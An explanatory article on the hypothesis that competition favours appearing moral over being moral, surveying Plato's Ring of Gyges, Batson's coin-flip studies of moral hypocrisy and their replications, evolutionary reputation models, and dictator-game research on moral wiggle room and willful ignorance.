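# Selection for Appearing Moral Rather Than Being Moral

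## What separates being moral from appearing moral?

Selection for appearing moral rather than being moral is a hypothesis about how competition affects moral agents. A good reputation brings help and trust, but moral conduct requires some sacrifice. If agents can sometimes get the reputation without making the sacrifice, those who do may do better than those who make it, and may in time replace them. Philosophers argued over a version of this idea long before anyone had a theory of evolution. Psychologists have since studied the motives involved, and biologists have modelled when honest conduct survives.

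The classic version comes from Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue in which Socrates defends the value of justice. In Book II, a young man named Glaucon divides good things into three classes: those people want for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those they want both for themselves and for their results, such as health; and those they put up with only for the results, such as exercise or medical treatment. Socrates places justice in the second class. Glaucon replies that most people treat it as a chore they perform for rewards and reputation. He says he does not hold this view himself, but he argues for it as hard as he can because he has never heard a satisfactory answer to it.

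Glaucon's main device is a story about Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it on his finger makes him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up stealing and killing as they pleased, which would prove that people are just only because they have to be. He adds that people would think anyone who owned the ring and never misused it an idiot, though they would praise him to one another's faces. Glaucon offers no evidence for these predictions about human behaviour beyond their plausibility.

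The ring takes away the risk of exposure. To compare the just and unjust lives, Glaucon also has to take away the rewards of a good name, so he imagines two extreme cases. One man is perfectly unjust and has the greatest reputation for justice, since "the highest reach of injustice is, to be deemed just when you are not". He knows what he can get away with, and he can talk his way out of trouble if a misdeed comes to light. The other man is perfectly just, and everyone thinks him the worst of men until he dies. Glaucon gives him this reputation because if the just man also seemed just, people would honour and reward him, and nobody could tell whether he was just for the sake of justice or the honours.

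Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that ordinary moral education already teaches the lesson. In *The Republic*, he describes parents and tutors who recommend justice for the offices and marriages that a good name brings. A quick-witted youth who listens to them will conclude that the good name is what matters. The youth admits that hiding wrongdoing is difficult, but replies that "nothing great is easy" and that he can join secret clubs and hire teachers of rhetoric. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue trying to answer the brothers. In *The Righteous Mind*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2012) agrees with Glaucon that people care far more about reputation than about reality, and infers that an ethical society should keep everyone's reputation at stake all the time.

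### Four types of agent

Glaucon's two men differ both in what others think of them and in what they do when tempted. Combining these differences gives four types of person.

| | Resists temptation | Yields to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reputation** | Moral, and known for it | The hypocrite (Glaucon's unjust man) |
| **Bad reputation** | Moral, but thought immoral (Glaucon's just man) | Immoral, and known for it |

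Glaucon compared the hypocrite with the misjudged just man because in those two cases reputation does not match conduct. The selection hypothesis is that competition increases the number of hypocrites.

The table classifies agents by their conduct, not their motives. Someone may resist temptation because they care about doing right, because they fear getting caught, or, as Adeimantus suggests, because they are too old or timid for crime. Someone who yields may have planned to, or may have meant to behave well and found the temptation stronger than they expected. In everyday life, people accused of hypocrisy are mostly accused of word-deed inconsistency (professing a standard and breaking it), whether or not they meant to break it.

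### Integrity, hypocrisy and altruism

In *Moral masquerades*, the social psychologist C. Daniel Batson (2008) distinguishes two motives. *Moral integrity* is the motive to actually be moral, and *moral hypocrisy* is the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. He reports that his experiments found little moral integrity and a good deal of moral hypocrisy.

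A person moved by moral hypocrisy wants to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. When they can't avoid those sacrifices, they make them and behave exactly as a person of integrity would. The two motives lead to different behavior only when a person can look good without doing good. Even then, a lapse doesn't prove hypocrisy, because some people at first intend to be moral and give up the goal once they see what they would have to sacrifice. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, calls this *overpowered integrity*.

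Batson's two motives, moral integrity and moral hypocrisy, both differ from altruism. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) distinguish motives by their ultimate goal, which is what a person wants for its own sake. The ultimate goal is one's own welfare in egoism, the welfare of one or more other individuals in altruism, the welfare of a group in collectivism, and upholding a moral principle in principlism. Moral integrity is a form of principlism, and moral hypocrisy is a form of egoism because the hypocrite wants a good reputation for how it benefits him.

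In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, May (2017) replies to Batson with a stock case from moral philosophy, in which a man visits a friend in hospital. The man may go because visiting is the right thing to do, which is integrity, or because he wants his friend to feel better, which is altruism. He may also go because their colleagues will hear of it, which is moral hypocrisy if he would stay at home given a decent excuse. The visit looks the same in each case. Some philosophers think the altruist is the best of the three and find the dutiful visitor a little cold, while May holds that good character only sometimes requires moral integrity. So even if Batson is right that integrity is in short supply, that would not show that people are selfish, because they might be acting out of kindness.

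May also distinguishes wanting to appear moral to others from wanting to appear moral to oneself. He accepts that the first wish is egoistic, but argues that the second only makes sense in someone who already cares about being moral, because otherwise his own judgment of himself would not bother him. Batson treats self-deception as necessary for moral hypocrisy to fully achieve its goal. An excuse that a person makes only to himself can therefore be evidence that he cares about being moral, if May is right, or evidence of moral hypocrisy, if Batson is.

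### Motive and function

In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) distinguish the "how" of human morality from the "why". The "how" is the mental and social machinery that produces moral judgments, and the "why" is the set of effects on survival and reproduction that explain why humans have that machinery. A motive is part of the "how", while its *function*, the effect for which selection kept it, is part of the "why".

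A hunter might divide the meat evenly because she believes her companions deserve their share, and she might do the same if nobody could find out. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar, 2016) cites fieldwork among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia, which found that the hunters most often picked for joint hunts were the generous ones, not the most skilled. If that pattern held for long enough, a concern for fairness could have spread because it earned trust. But the hunter need not be thinking about trust when she divides the meat, and her concern for fairness is sincere even if it spread for that reason.

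The claim that morality evolved for reputation does not entail that people care only about reputation, because the first claim is about a function and the second is about a motive, and several motives can serve one function. Heintz and colleagues describe two motives that would both help a person attract partners. In what they call the *calculated Machiavellian strategy*, the agent wants material benefits and understands that building a good reputation sometimes brings them. The other motive is a real preference for treating people well, which the agent acts on without thinking of later gain, but which brings that gain anyway. Since both motives serve the same function, we cannot infer from the function which of them is at work in a given person.

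Specialists also confuse evolutionary explanations with motives. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* quotes the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who concede that evolutionary explanations "remain silent as to the proximate motives" behind helping. The same article complains that theorists in their camp nonetheless attribute shrewd self-interest to reciprocal altruists (animals or people who help those likely to help them back). Robert Trivers, the biologist behind the theory of reciprocal altruism, had proposed a different motive, anger at cheats. The word "altruistic" adds to the confusion. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises that of others, so an insect can be altruistic without thinking, whereas in ordinary speech the word requires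 an intention to help.

The reputational function of moral behavior proves neither sincerity nor insincerity, and some people may well be entirely calculating.

### Selection and reputation in the models

*Selection* is the process by which variants that do better leave more copies and so become common. Copying may happen through genetic inheritance or through imitation of those who are succeeding.

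Most models of helping start from a simple exchange. A donor can give up something worth *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit, *b*, or can refuse. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment with Swiss students in which a donor gave up 2 francs so that another student received 4, so *c* = 2 and *b* = 4. The group gains from every gift, but the donor ends up with less unless the gift is somehow returned.

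*Indirect reciprocity* is one way that helping others can benefit the helper. A sees B help C, and A later helps B. The same two people never have to meet twice, unlike in direct reciprocity, where the person B helped returns the help. B needs a reputation that reaches third parties. In the simplest version, everyone has a score that rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse, and donors help only people with positive scores.

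In *partner choice*, an agent is free to leave a bad partner for a better one. *Free to choose* contrasts this with partner control, in which the agent stays and tries to correct the partner by retaliating. Under partner choice, selection favours whatever makes others want to deal with you, and also the skill of telling good partners from bad ones, which Heintz and colleagues call *strategic vigilance*.

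An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, test for this in simulations by giving 99 per cent of a population one strategy and 1 per cent another, to see whether the rarer one spreads. They focus mainly on the *honest strategy*, which helps recipients in good standing whether or not anyone is looking, and the *hypocritical strategy*, which helps in public and refuses in private. Which of them lasts depends partly on how often private acts become known.

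Both names describe only behaviour. Ohtsuki and colleagues offer a cynical reading of the honest strategy, though they admit it is tempting to credit it with higher morals. On this reading, the strategy survives only where others learn of private refusals often enough that helping in private benefits the helper on average, so a purely self-interested person could follow it as faithfully as a moral one.

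### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for pessimism runs as follows.

1. Agents with a reputation for being moral receive more help and trust than agents without one.
2. Acting morally costs something.
3. An agent can sometimes have the reputation without paying the cost.
4. Agents who manage this outcompete agents who pay.
5. Greater intelligence helps pretenders more than it helps the observers who try to catch them.

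Therefore competition leaves agents who know morality well and are not committed to acting on it.

The first two premises describe a tension that most evolutionary theories of morality assume. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* frames it as a trade-off between immediate gains and long-term damage to reputation. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on helping, explains the reward side. Observers learn something about people who make sacrifices to help, and observers who pay attention can pick better partners. The cost in the second premise is often a forgone gain rather than money spent, such as the profit from a lie the agent did not tell.

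The third premise is modest because it requires an opening only "sometimes". The opening might be an unseen act or an excuse everyone accepts.

The argument depends much more on the fourth premise, that over the long run a pretender saves more by refusing help in private than it can expect to lose through exposure. Each private refusal saves it *c* but risks exposure, after which others may refuse it help worth *b*, perhaps many times. The fourth premise does not follow from the third, because a trick that sometimes works can still lose more than it saves.

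Intelligence should make agents better both at faking morality and at spotting fakes. The fifth premise is that faking improves faster. If this is true, the share of pretenders grows as agents get smarter. Without this premise, the argument would describe a stable mixture of moral agents and pretenders, with as many pretenders as observers fail to catch.

The agents in the conclusion know morality *well* because a pretender has to anticipate what others will condemn, and one who misreads the local standards gets caught. Selection would therefore keep the knowledge. It would discard the commitment only if commitment put agents at a disadvantage by leading them to pay when a pretender would have kept the money and got away with it. If commitment also brings an advantage that a pretender cannot copy, such as convincing observers more reliably than pretending does, the same competition could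 favour agents who are committed.

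## Do people try to look fair without being fair?

Batson's claim that moral hypocrisy is common and moral integrity scarce rests largely on one laboratory task, which Sie (2015) describes in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. A student arrives for what she believes is a study of rewards and performance. The experimenters describe an easy job that earns a raffle ticket, with a chance of winning $30, and a tedious job that earns nothing. They ask her to decide which job she will do and which will go to another participant, who does not actually exist. They tell her that she will never meet this person, who will never learn that anybody made the choice. She then decides alone behind a closed door.

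*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reported three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In Study 1, the experimenters did not mention morality. Of 20 participants, 16 gave themselves the good task, and only 1 said afterwards that this had been moral. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who took the good task rated their choice 4.4 on average, according to Sie, while those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4. Those who took the good task acted selfishly, but they did not pretend to be fair.

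In Study 2, participants had a way to pretend to be fair. The experimenters told them that people in earlier sessions had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance at the good task, and gave them a coin they could flip. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it. Nine of those ten then took the good task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip it.

Ten flips of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of these give the participants nine wins and one gives them ten, so the chance of nine or more wins is 11/1024, or about 1 per cent. Some of the flippers almost certainly lost and took the good task anyway, though nobody can tell which ones. About five of the ten should have lost, and only one gave the good task away, so the most likely number who did this is four.

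The flippers also thought well of what they had done. Those who took the good task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average, against 3.56 for those who took it without flipping, even though both groups left the other person with the dull task.

In Study 3, the remaining 40 participants could accept an assignment that the experimenter had already made. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the good task. They had no private coin flip to fudge, so anyone who rejected the assignment did so openly. The result shows that people accept a fair procedure more readily when it favours them, but it is weaker evidence than Study 2 of whether they wanted to look fair.

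### What the follow-up experiments ruled out

The coin in Study 2 was unlabelled, so a participant could have seen heads and persuaded herself that she had meant heads to be her side. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, ruled this out by labelling each side of the coin with the person who would get the good task. The results among those who flipped the coin were still not fair. According to *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), usually 85 to 90 per cent of the participants who flipped a coin in Batson's studies took the good task.

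The morality ratings also had a weakness. Some flippers in Study 2 had won honestly and had good reason to rate their choice highly, which alone might have raised the group's average. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested this by finding out who had cheated. According to Sie, the experimenters watched secretly through a tiny opening in the paper over a window, and told the two sides of the coin apart by the colour of their labels. Participants who flipped and cheated still rated their choice as more moral than did those who took the good task without flipping (5.56 against 3.89). But the gap is less than half the size of the 1997 gap, which suggests that honest winners produced a good part of the earlier difference.

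Batson, Thompson and Chen also considered whether people falsified the flip because they were not thinking about social standards of fairness, but found no support for this explanation.

Batson's explanation is that people who cheat after losing the coin flip can still think of themselves as fair because they avoid comparing what they do with what they believe is right. The 1999 paper tested this with a mirror, because earlier research had found that people cheat less when something makes them self-conscious. In front of the mirror, half of those who flipped the coin took the good task, as would be expected with a fair coin. Among those who did not flip, the share who took it fell to 62 per cent. These results also rule out some more mundane explanations, such as a biased coin or confusing instructions.

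When the experimenters left out the remark about fairness, the mirror instead led participants to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour. In this small group, four people said the most moral thing was to take the good task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

Another variation bears more directly on the wish to look fair. The experimenters announced that the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned, which changed only who would know about the flip. Sie reports that the share of participants who used the coin rose from 50 to 80 per cent, but the division of the tasks stayed the same.

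### What happened with larger samples

All of this evidence comes from very few people. The 1997 result depends on ten people who flipped the coin, and Defever points out that the mirror result does too.

Defever repeated the experiment at Michigan State University with Batson's own materials, a labelled coin and a video camera. He analysed 161 students, of whom 81 flipped the coin. Of these, 57 (70 per cent) took the good task, and the video showed that 16 of them had lost the flip. This confirms that some people cheat on the coin flip, though fewer than Batson's figures imply.

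His mirrors made little difference to the share of flippers who took the good task, which was 68 per cent with no mirror, 73 per cent with one and 70 per cent with mirrors all around. If the true rate is 70 per cent, five or fewer people in a group of ten would take the good task about 15 per cent of the time by chance. The 1999 mirror result therefore deserves little weight until someone repeats it with a larger group. That result was the main evidence that people are able to cheat because they don't compare their conduct with their standards.

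Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) moved the task online in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*. American adults divided two arithmetic tasks, one lasting 5 minutes and the other 20, between themselves and an anonymous partner. They could take the short task, take the long one, or flip their own coin and report the result. In one of the three studies, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser rigged to give everyone the long task, so anyone who used it and then started the short task had cheated.

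The table compares these experiments. The last column estimates how many losers overrode the result, assuming for the coin studies that half the flippers lost and every winner took the better task.

| Study | Chose the fair method | Of those, took the better task | Losers who overrode the result (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, Study 2 | 10 of 20 | 9 (90%) | 80% |
| Defever | 81 of 161 | 57 (70%) | 41% |
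| Dong and colleagues, Study 1 | 101 of 218 | 69 (68%) | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 3 | 242 of 607 | 168 (69%) | 39% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 2 (rigged randomiser) | 236 of 326 | 205 of 233 who went on to choose (88%) | 88% |

The three larger coin studies found similar rates of cheating among losers, about half of Batson's. Roughly 60 per cent of losers seem to have accepted a result they could have changed. The results with the rigged randomiser were different. Dong and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted whether it was random, and someone who thinks a draw is fixed has less reason to respect it. Clicking on a randomiser is also easier than finding a coin, which may be why so many more people chose it.

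No one appears to have run a preregistered direct replication of Batson's coin experiment, meaning one with a plan published before the data were collected. Study 3 by Dong and colleagues comes closest, but it was preregistered as a test of whether feeling morally superior changes behaviour. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated a different well-known experiment, in which people had forgiven members of their own group more readily than outsiders. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that attempt as a failure. The failure casts doubt on a finding about group loyalty but does not change the evidence for the coin results.

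### Children, and adults who value morality

If people learn to value appearing fair, children of different ages should use the coin differently. In *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012) gave children aged 6 to 11 a good prize and a bad prize to divide with another child. The children could decide themselves or flip a coin in private. Older children were much more likely to flip, but just as likely as younger ones to end up with the good prize. The children also reported winning more often than chance would predict. The journal version, *Children develop a veil of fairness* (2014), concludes that a growing concern with appearing fair may partly explain why children behave more fairly as they get older.

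Shaw and colleagues also tested children aged 6 to 8 without a coin. In one condition of their first experiment, the child and an absent child each had two erasers, and the experimenter asked whether to give the child a spare one or throw it away. In another, the experimenter believed the child had only one, because an assistant had slipped the child a second while the experimenter was out of the room. Taking the spare would then seem to give both children the same number, but the child would actually have more. Across two experiments of this type, most children chose fairly when the experimenter knew the facts, and fewer did when they could be unfair and still look fair.

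The eraser result is more telling than the coin result because it came from changing what the experimenter knew. Older children may flip a coin more often partly because they have learned that it is a fair way to settle things, though they apparently have not learned to abide by the result.

One co-author, Francesca Gino, has since faced questions about the data in some of her other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report where their data came from, four of them say she did not help collect the data for any of these experiments. Shaw adds that Gino helped design the coin study but did not analyse it.

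Dong and colleagues tested whether adults who value morality cheat less. Participants first answered questions about how much being caring, fair and honest mattered to them, which psychologists call their *moral identity*. Some then received invented test results that rated them more moral than most people. In Study 3, 51 per cent of this group avoided openly taking the short task, compared with 43 per cent of those told they were about average. People with a stronger moral identity also avoided it more often. But neither the flattery nor moral identity made a detectable difference to what people reported after flipping a coin in private.

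People with a stronger moral identity cheated less only in the study with the rigged randomiser, and Dong and colleagues suspect that they thought the experimenters could trace them. That would fit the idea that saying one values morality is partly a way of presenting oneself. But nearly everyone claimed to value it. The average score in Study 3 was 6.2 out of 7, which makes it hard to distinguish the people who value morality most from the rest, so a modest effect on private honesty could have gone unnoticed.

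Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022), in *Being good to look good*, examined the same idea using survey answers from 34,323 people in 25 European countries. Respondents who said they valued the welfare of others judged offences such as false insurance claims more harshly. The link was slightly stronger among those who also cared about status and admiration, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence on its own. These respondents also admitted to fewer offences of their own, though the survey cannot show whether they behaved better or just admitted to less. In the paper's later experiments, with 700 people, those who claimed a strong moral character judged others more harshly than themselves, particularly if they cared about their reputation.

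### Did fairness require a coin flip?

Fernandez-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010) argue in *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* that Batson's instructions created the inconsistency he found. One person's gain was the other's loss, and an ordinary norm allows people to look after themselves in that position. By letting participants choose in private, the experimenters invited them to follow that norm. They then asked what the most moral choice would have been, which invited participants to endorse a *supererogatory* standard, one that goes beyond duty. A participant who cooperated both times would therefore look like a hypocrite. When Fernandez-Dols and colleagues removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

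This is a serious objection to Study 1, where the only evidence is a mismatch between what people did and what they later called moral. It explains the coin flippers less well. If looking after oneself was acceptable, a person who wanted the good task could have taken it without flipping, as many did. The flippers may have used the coin because the instructions hinted that they should, but flipping it to satisfy an experimenter and then taking the good task regardless of the result is close to what Batson means by appearing moral. Dong and colleagues also found cheating when they listed the coin as just one of three options, although their participants had just answered questions about how much they valued fairness. Batson and Collins (2011) restated the original conclusion in *Moral Hypocrisy* a year after the criticism appeared.

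Sie objects that Batson takes a debatable moral principle for granted. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries and both notice an expensive-looking bracelet. It would be awkward for either to grab it, because they plainly have equal claims. If one arrives first and sees the bracelet alone, offering the latecomer a coin toss would be kind, but few people would think it a duty. The participant in Batson's experiment resembles the person who arrived first, because she was lucky enough to be given the choice and the other person is nowhere in sight. When the experimenters bring up fairness, they imply that the two have equal claims, and the participant may go along with that without accepting it.

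On this view, a person who calls the coin flip "most moral" may mean only that it would be the most admirable choice. The answers of Defever's participants are consistent with this reading. When asked for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 72 per cent named an even-handed method such as a coin flip or said to give the other person the good task. Only 2 of the 161 said to take the good task oneself, and thirteen said the decision was not a moral matter. Someone can give any of these answers without believing that she wronged anybody by choosing for herself. The average rating of 4.4 in Batson's Study 1, close to the middle of the scale, also seems to fit a person who feels she could have done better more than one who feels guilty.

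Sie also reinterprets the mirror experiment in which participants said that taking the good task was moral. Batson thinks they invented a standard to suit themselves. Sie suggests that, without being told what was fair, they may have judged the situation more accurately. Their answers fit either explanation, and the group was too small to support much of a conclusion.

Sie has a good defence of people who openly took the good task, but it does not cover those who flipped the coin, lost and took it anyway. In the online version, participants had to report how the coin landed, and a false report is a lie whether or not they owed anyone a flip. Sie argues that such people cared so much about morality that they deceived themselves about what they were doing, but she does not claim that they behaved well. Her account is close to May's view of people who want to appear moral to themselves.

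### Motives of those who flipped and those who did not

A person moved by moral hypocrisy should take any chance to look fair without giving anything up. Batson's participants could do this by flipping the coin and ignoring the result, but about half did not. In 1997, nine of the 20 took the good task without flipping the coin. So did 63 of Defever's 161 participants (39 per cent), and 45 and 53 per cent of participants in the two online coin studies.

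These people outnumber the ones who cheated on the coin. About 4 of Batson's 20 participants cheated, as did about 16 of Defever's 161 and, by the same estimate, fewer than one in ten in each of the online coin studies. Only the cheats clearly went through a fair procedure and then ignored the result when they lost. Those who chose openly may have believed that the choice was theirs to make, or they may not have cared what an experimenter thought of them. Some may even have felt that faking a coin flip was worse than open selfishness, so not flipping was a kind of honesty to them.

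The cheats may have planned to cheat from the start, or they may have meant to be fair and changed their minds on losing the flip, which would be overpowered integrity. In one of Batson's experiments, which Sie describes, participants could let the experimenter flip the coin, which ruled out cheating. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80 per cent let the experimenter flip it. Someone who only wanted to look fair would have flipped the coin herself, so most of these people seem to have meant to be fair at first. When the experimenters told participants that poor performance on the dull task would bring mild electric shocks, only 25 per cent let the experimenter flip, and half the participants assigned themselves the good task without any flip.

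*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (Lönnqvist et al., 2014) reports the less flattering finding that, when a coin determined how much money participants received, they were willing to use it only if they could fudge the result. The stakes may explain the difference from Batson's results. Risking a raffle ticket to be fair is a small sacrifice, and Batson's own participants became much less willing to leave the outcome to chance once they faced electric shocks.

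Researchers can learn nothing about motive from the winners, because an honest person and a hypocrite both take the good task when the coin favours them. The losers who accepted the result are more informative. They could have ignored the coin, but they gave up a raffle ticket or spent an extra 15 minutes on arithmetic. A wish for a good reputation cannot easily explain that unless they suspected that someone was watching, and a camera was watching them in Defever's booth.

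## What do people do when selfishness can be excused?

Batson's participants who lost the coin flip had to ignore the result to favor themselves and still look fair. Selfishness is often easier to excuse in everyday life. For example, a shopper who never asks how a factory treats its workers can buy a cheap shirt without deciding to harm anyone. Economists use the term *moral wiggle room* for a feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without appearing selfish to others or to themselves.

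Researchers usually study this question with the *dictator game*. One participant, the dictator, divides some money with a recipient, who must accept whatever the dictator gives. Someone who cared only about money would keep it all, but dictators give away 28% on average, according to earlier research cited in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016). Many researchers took such gifts as evidence that people want fair outcomes.

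*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) tested that reading with a simpler game. The dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. Being fair cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, so *c* = 1 and *b* = 4.

The experiment's best-known treatment hid the recipient's payoffs. Dictators knew that option A paid them $6 and option B paid them $5, but not which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

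| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| **Option B** | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

Dictators could click a button, for free, to find out whether A would hurt the recipient. A fair dictator who clicks can take A when it is harmless and B when it isn't, so the recipient always gets $5 and she gets $5.50 on average. If she doesn't click, the recipient gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she may as well take A and get $6. Clicking therefore costs her 50 cents on average and brings the recipient $2. Dictators face the same four-to-one trade when the payoffs are visible, so anyone willing to make it then should be willing to click.

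*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua 2025), a review of this research, reports that 44 per cent of the dictators chose without looking at the hidden payoffs. Psychologists and economists call avoiding available information about the harm one's choice may do *willful ignorance*. Dana and colleagues found that dictators were significantly less generous when they had to choose whether to look than when they could see all the payoffs. They concluded that many people who behave fairly when the consequences are known do so mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others".

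Generosity also fell in their other treatments, which provided different excuses. In one, the recipient could not tell whether the dictator had made the choice. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, describes another, in which two dictators, Alice and Bob, chose at the same time and a third person, Cindy, received less only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to be selfish than a dictator acting alone. Yet Alice's choice matters only when Bob has chosen selfishly, and then it decides Cindy's payoff just as it would if Alice were alone (though being fair now costs Bob a dollar as well). This treatment is weaker evidence about appearances than the hidden payoffs are, because Cindy can infer from a $1 payment that both dictators were selfish, and Alice may just have felt less responsible.

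### Excuse or inattention?

Later studies confirmed that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) got the same result with a double-blind procedure, meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people. Grossman and Hua found that 45 per cent of the 3,332 participants in 14 published articles stayed ignorant, though the figure ranged from 16 to 73 per cent between studies.

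The largest summary, *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Given the choice, 40 per cent avoided learning the consequences of their decisions, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants were told the consequences. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Vu gives the rates behind this difference. When people knew the consequences, 55 per cent chose to share equally, compared with 39 per cent when they had to decide whether to find out.

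People who don't click to learn the consequences of their choice may want an excuse, but they may also be confused or not paying attention. Vu tested this by comparing people who chose to learn the consequences with people who were told them. If people failed to click only through random inattention, the two groups should be equally generous. Those who chose to know were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically, which implies a rate of about 62 per cent. More generous people are therefore more likely to look at the consequences.

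Of every 100 people offered the information, 60 looked, and about 37 of those chose fairly. If the experimenters had told all 100 the facts, 55 would have chosen fairly. So, as a rough estimate, 18 of the 40 who looked away would have chosen fairly if told, and the other 22 would have taken the larger payment anyway.

Vu's comparison doesn't establish her inference that some people chose ignorance because they needed an excuse. Someone who has already decided to take the $6 has no use for the information and may skip it without wanting an excuse. If some fair-minded people also missed the button through inattention, the people who looked would still be more generous than average. Random inattention alone can't explain the 7-point gap, but the gap doesn't show how many of those 18 people wanted an excuse.

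Other experiments provide better evidence on whether laziness explains why people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua report that participants who would stay ignorant by default readily click to get the information when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. Laziness should stop them from clicking in either case. People also often seek out information that would not make them feel more obliged to give.

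Still, the excuse seems to depend on not having to think about it. In an experiment by Grossman, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fewer still did when the information appeared unless they declined it. In a later study, he and his colleagues substantially reduced ignorance by asking people to decide about the information on one screen and the money on the next. These changes would help an inattentive person notice the button, but would also make it harder for someone to pretend to herself that she had never considered it. Grossman and Hua think inattention and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. They also report studies that found no effect, including some in Norway and some where participants decided about donations.

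### Does it help if others look away too?

An excuse may work better when many people use it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* suggests that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when their peers share it. If so, dictators might persuade themselves that nobody else looks.

*I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) tested this with 1,020 American adults online. Participants first guessed how many earlier dictators had looked at the payoffs. Some then learned that 10, 30 or 70 per cent of people in a similar study had stayed ignorant, and all participants played the hidden-information game. Those who heard the 70 per cent figure avoided the information 12 percentage points more often than those who heard the 10 per cent figure. The 206 participants who had expected most others to stay ignorant responded most. Learning that only 10 per cent had done so reduced their own avoidance by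 about 20 percentage points.

Hua tested whether people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves by asking participants to guess how many others stayed ignorant. Half knew before guessing that they would be dictators, and the rest guessed before learning their role. If people distorted their beliefs to excuse themselves, the first group should have guessed higher, but the two groups gave nearly identical answers. Participants seem to have used the excuse without first distorting their view of others. This is evidence against only one form of self-deception, since they might still have had a flattering view of themselves.

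Hua also noticed that only 32 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant in the group that guessed what others do but received no information about them, compared with 62 per cent in an earlier study with a nearly identical game. If guessing what others do really halves ignorance, much of that ignorance must come from not thinking the choice through. But Hua had not planned this comparison, and the two studies may have differed in other ways.

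### What the excuse protects

Dana and colleagues attributed fair behaviour to a dislike of appearing unfair, but an excuse could change what people do for at least four reasons:

- **Social image:** observers will think less badly of someone who might not have known about the harm.
- **Self-image:** the dictator can keep thinking of herself as a fair person.
- **Norms:** the dictator may believe that taking $6 without looking breaks a weaker rule than knowingly leaving someone with $1, or breaks no rule at all.
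- **Guilt:** she expects to feel less bad about a harm that she never learned of.

Only the first of these is clearly a wish to appear moral to others. Batson and May would disagree about whether the second is moral hypocrisy. A dictator who thinks she has no duty to look isn't pretending, though her standard may be conveniently low. Expecting to feel guilty would hardly restrain someone who didn't care about the recipient or about doing right.

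There is some evidence that people avoid learning how their choices affect others to protect their reputation and their self-image. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which dictators, the players who decide how money is divided, received less blame if they were ignorant. This gives people who want a good reputation a practical reason to stay ignorant. But reputation doesn't seem to be the only reason, because Larson and Capra still found willful ignorance when nobody could connect a choice with the person who made it. Vu and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with people seeking excuses to maintain a positive self-image.

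Hua's results suggest that norms matter too. Participants rated staying ignorant as more socially appropriate when told that 70 per cent of people did it than when told that 30 per cent did, but their own moral judgment of it did not change.

The role of an audience is clearer when the excuse is an earlier good deed. In *moral licensing*, people who have just behaved well then behave worse than they otherwise would. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations when someone was observing the participants and 0.13 when nobody was.

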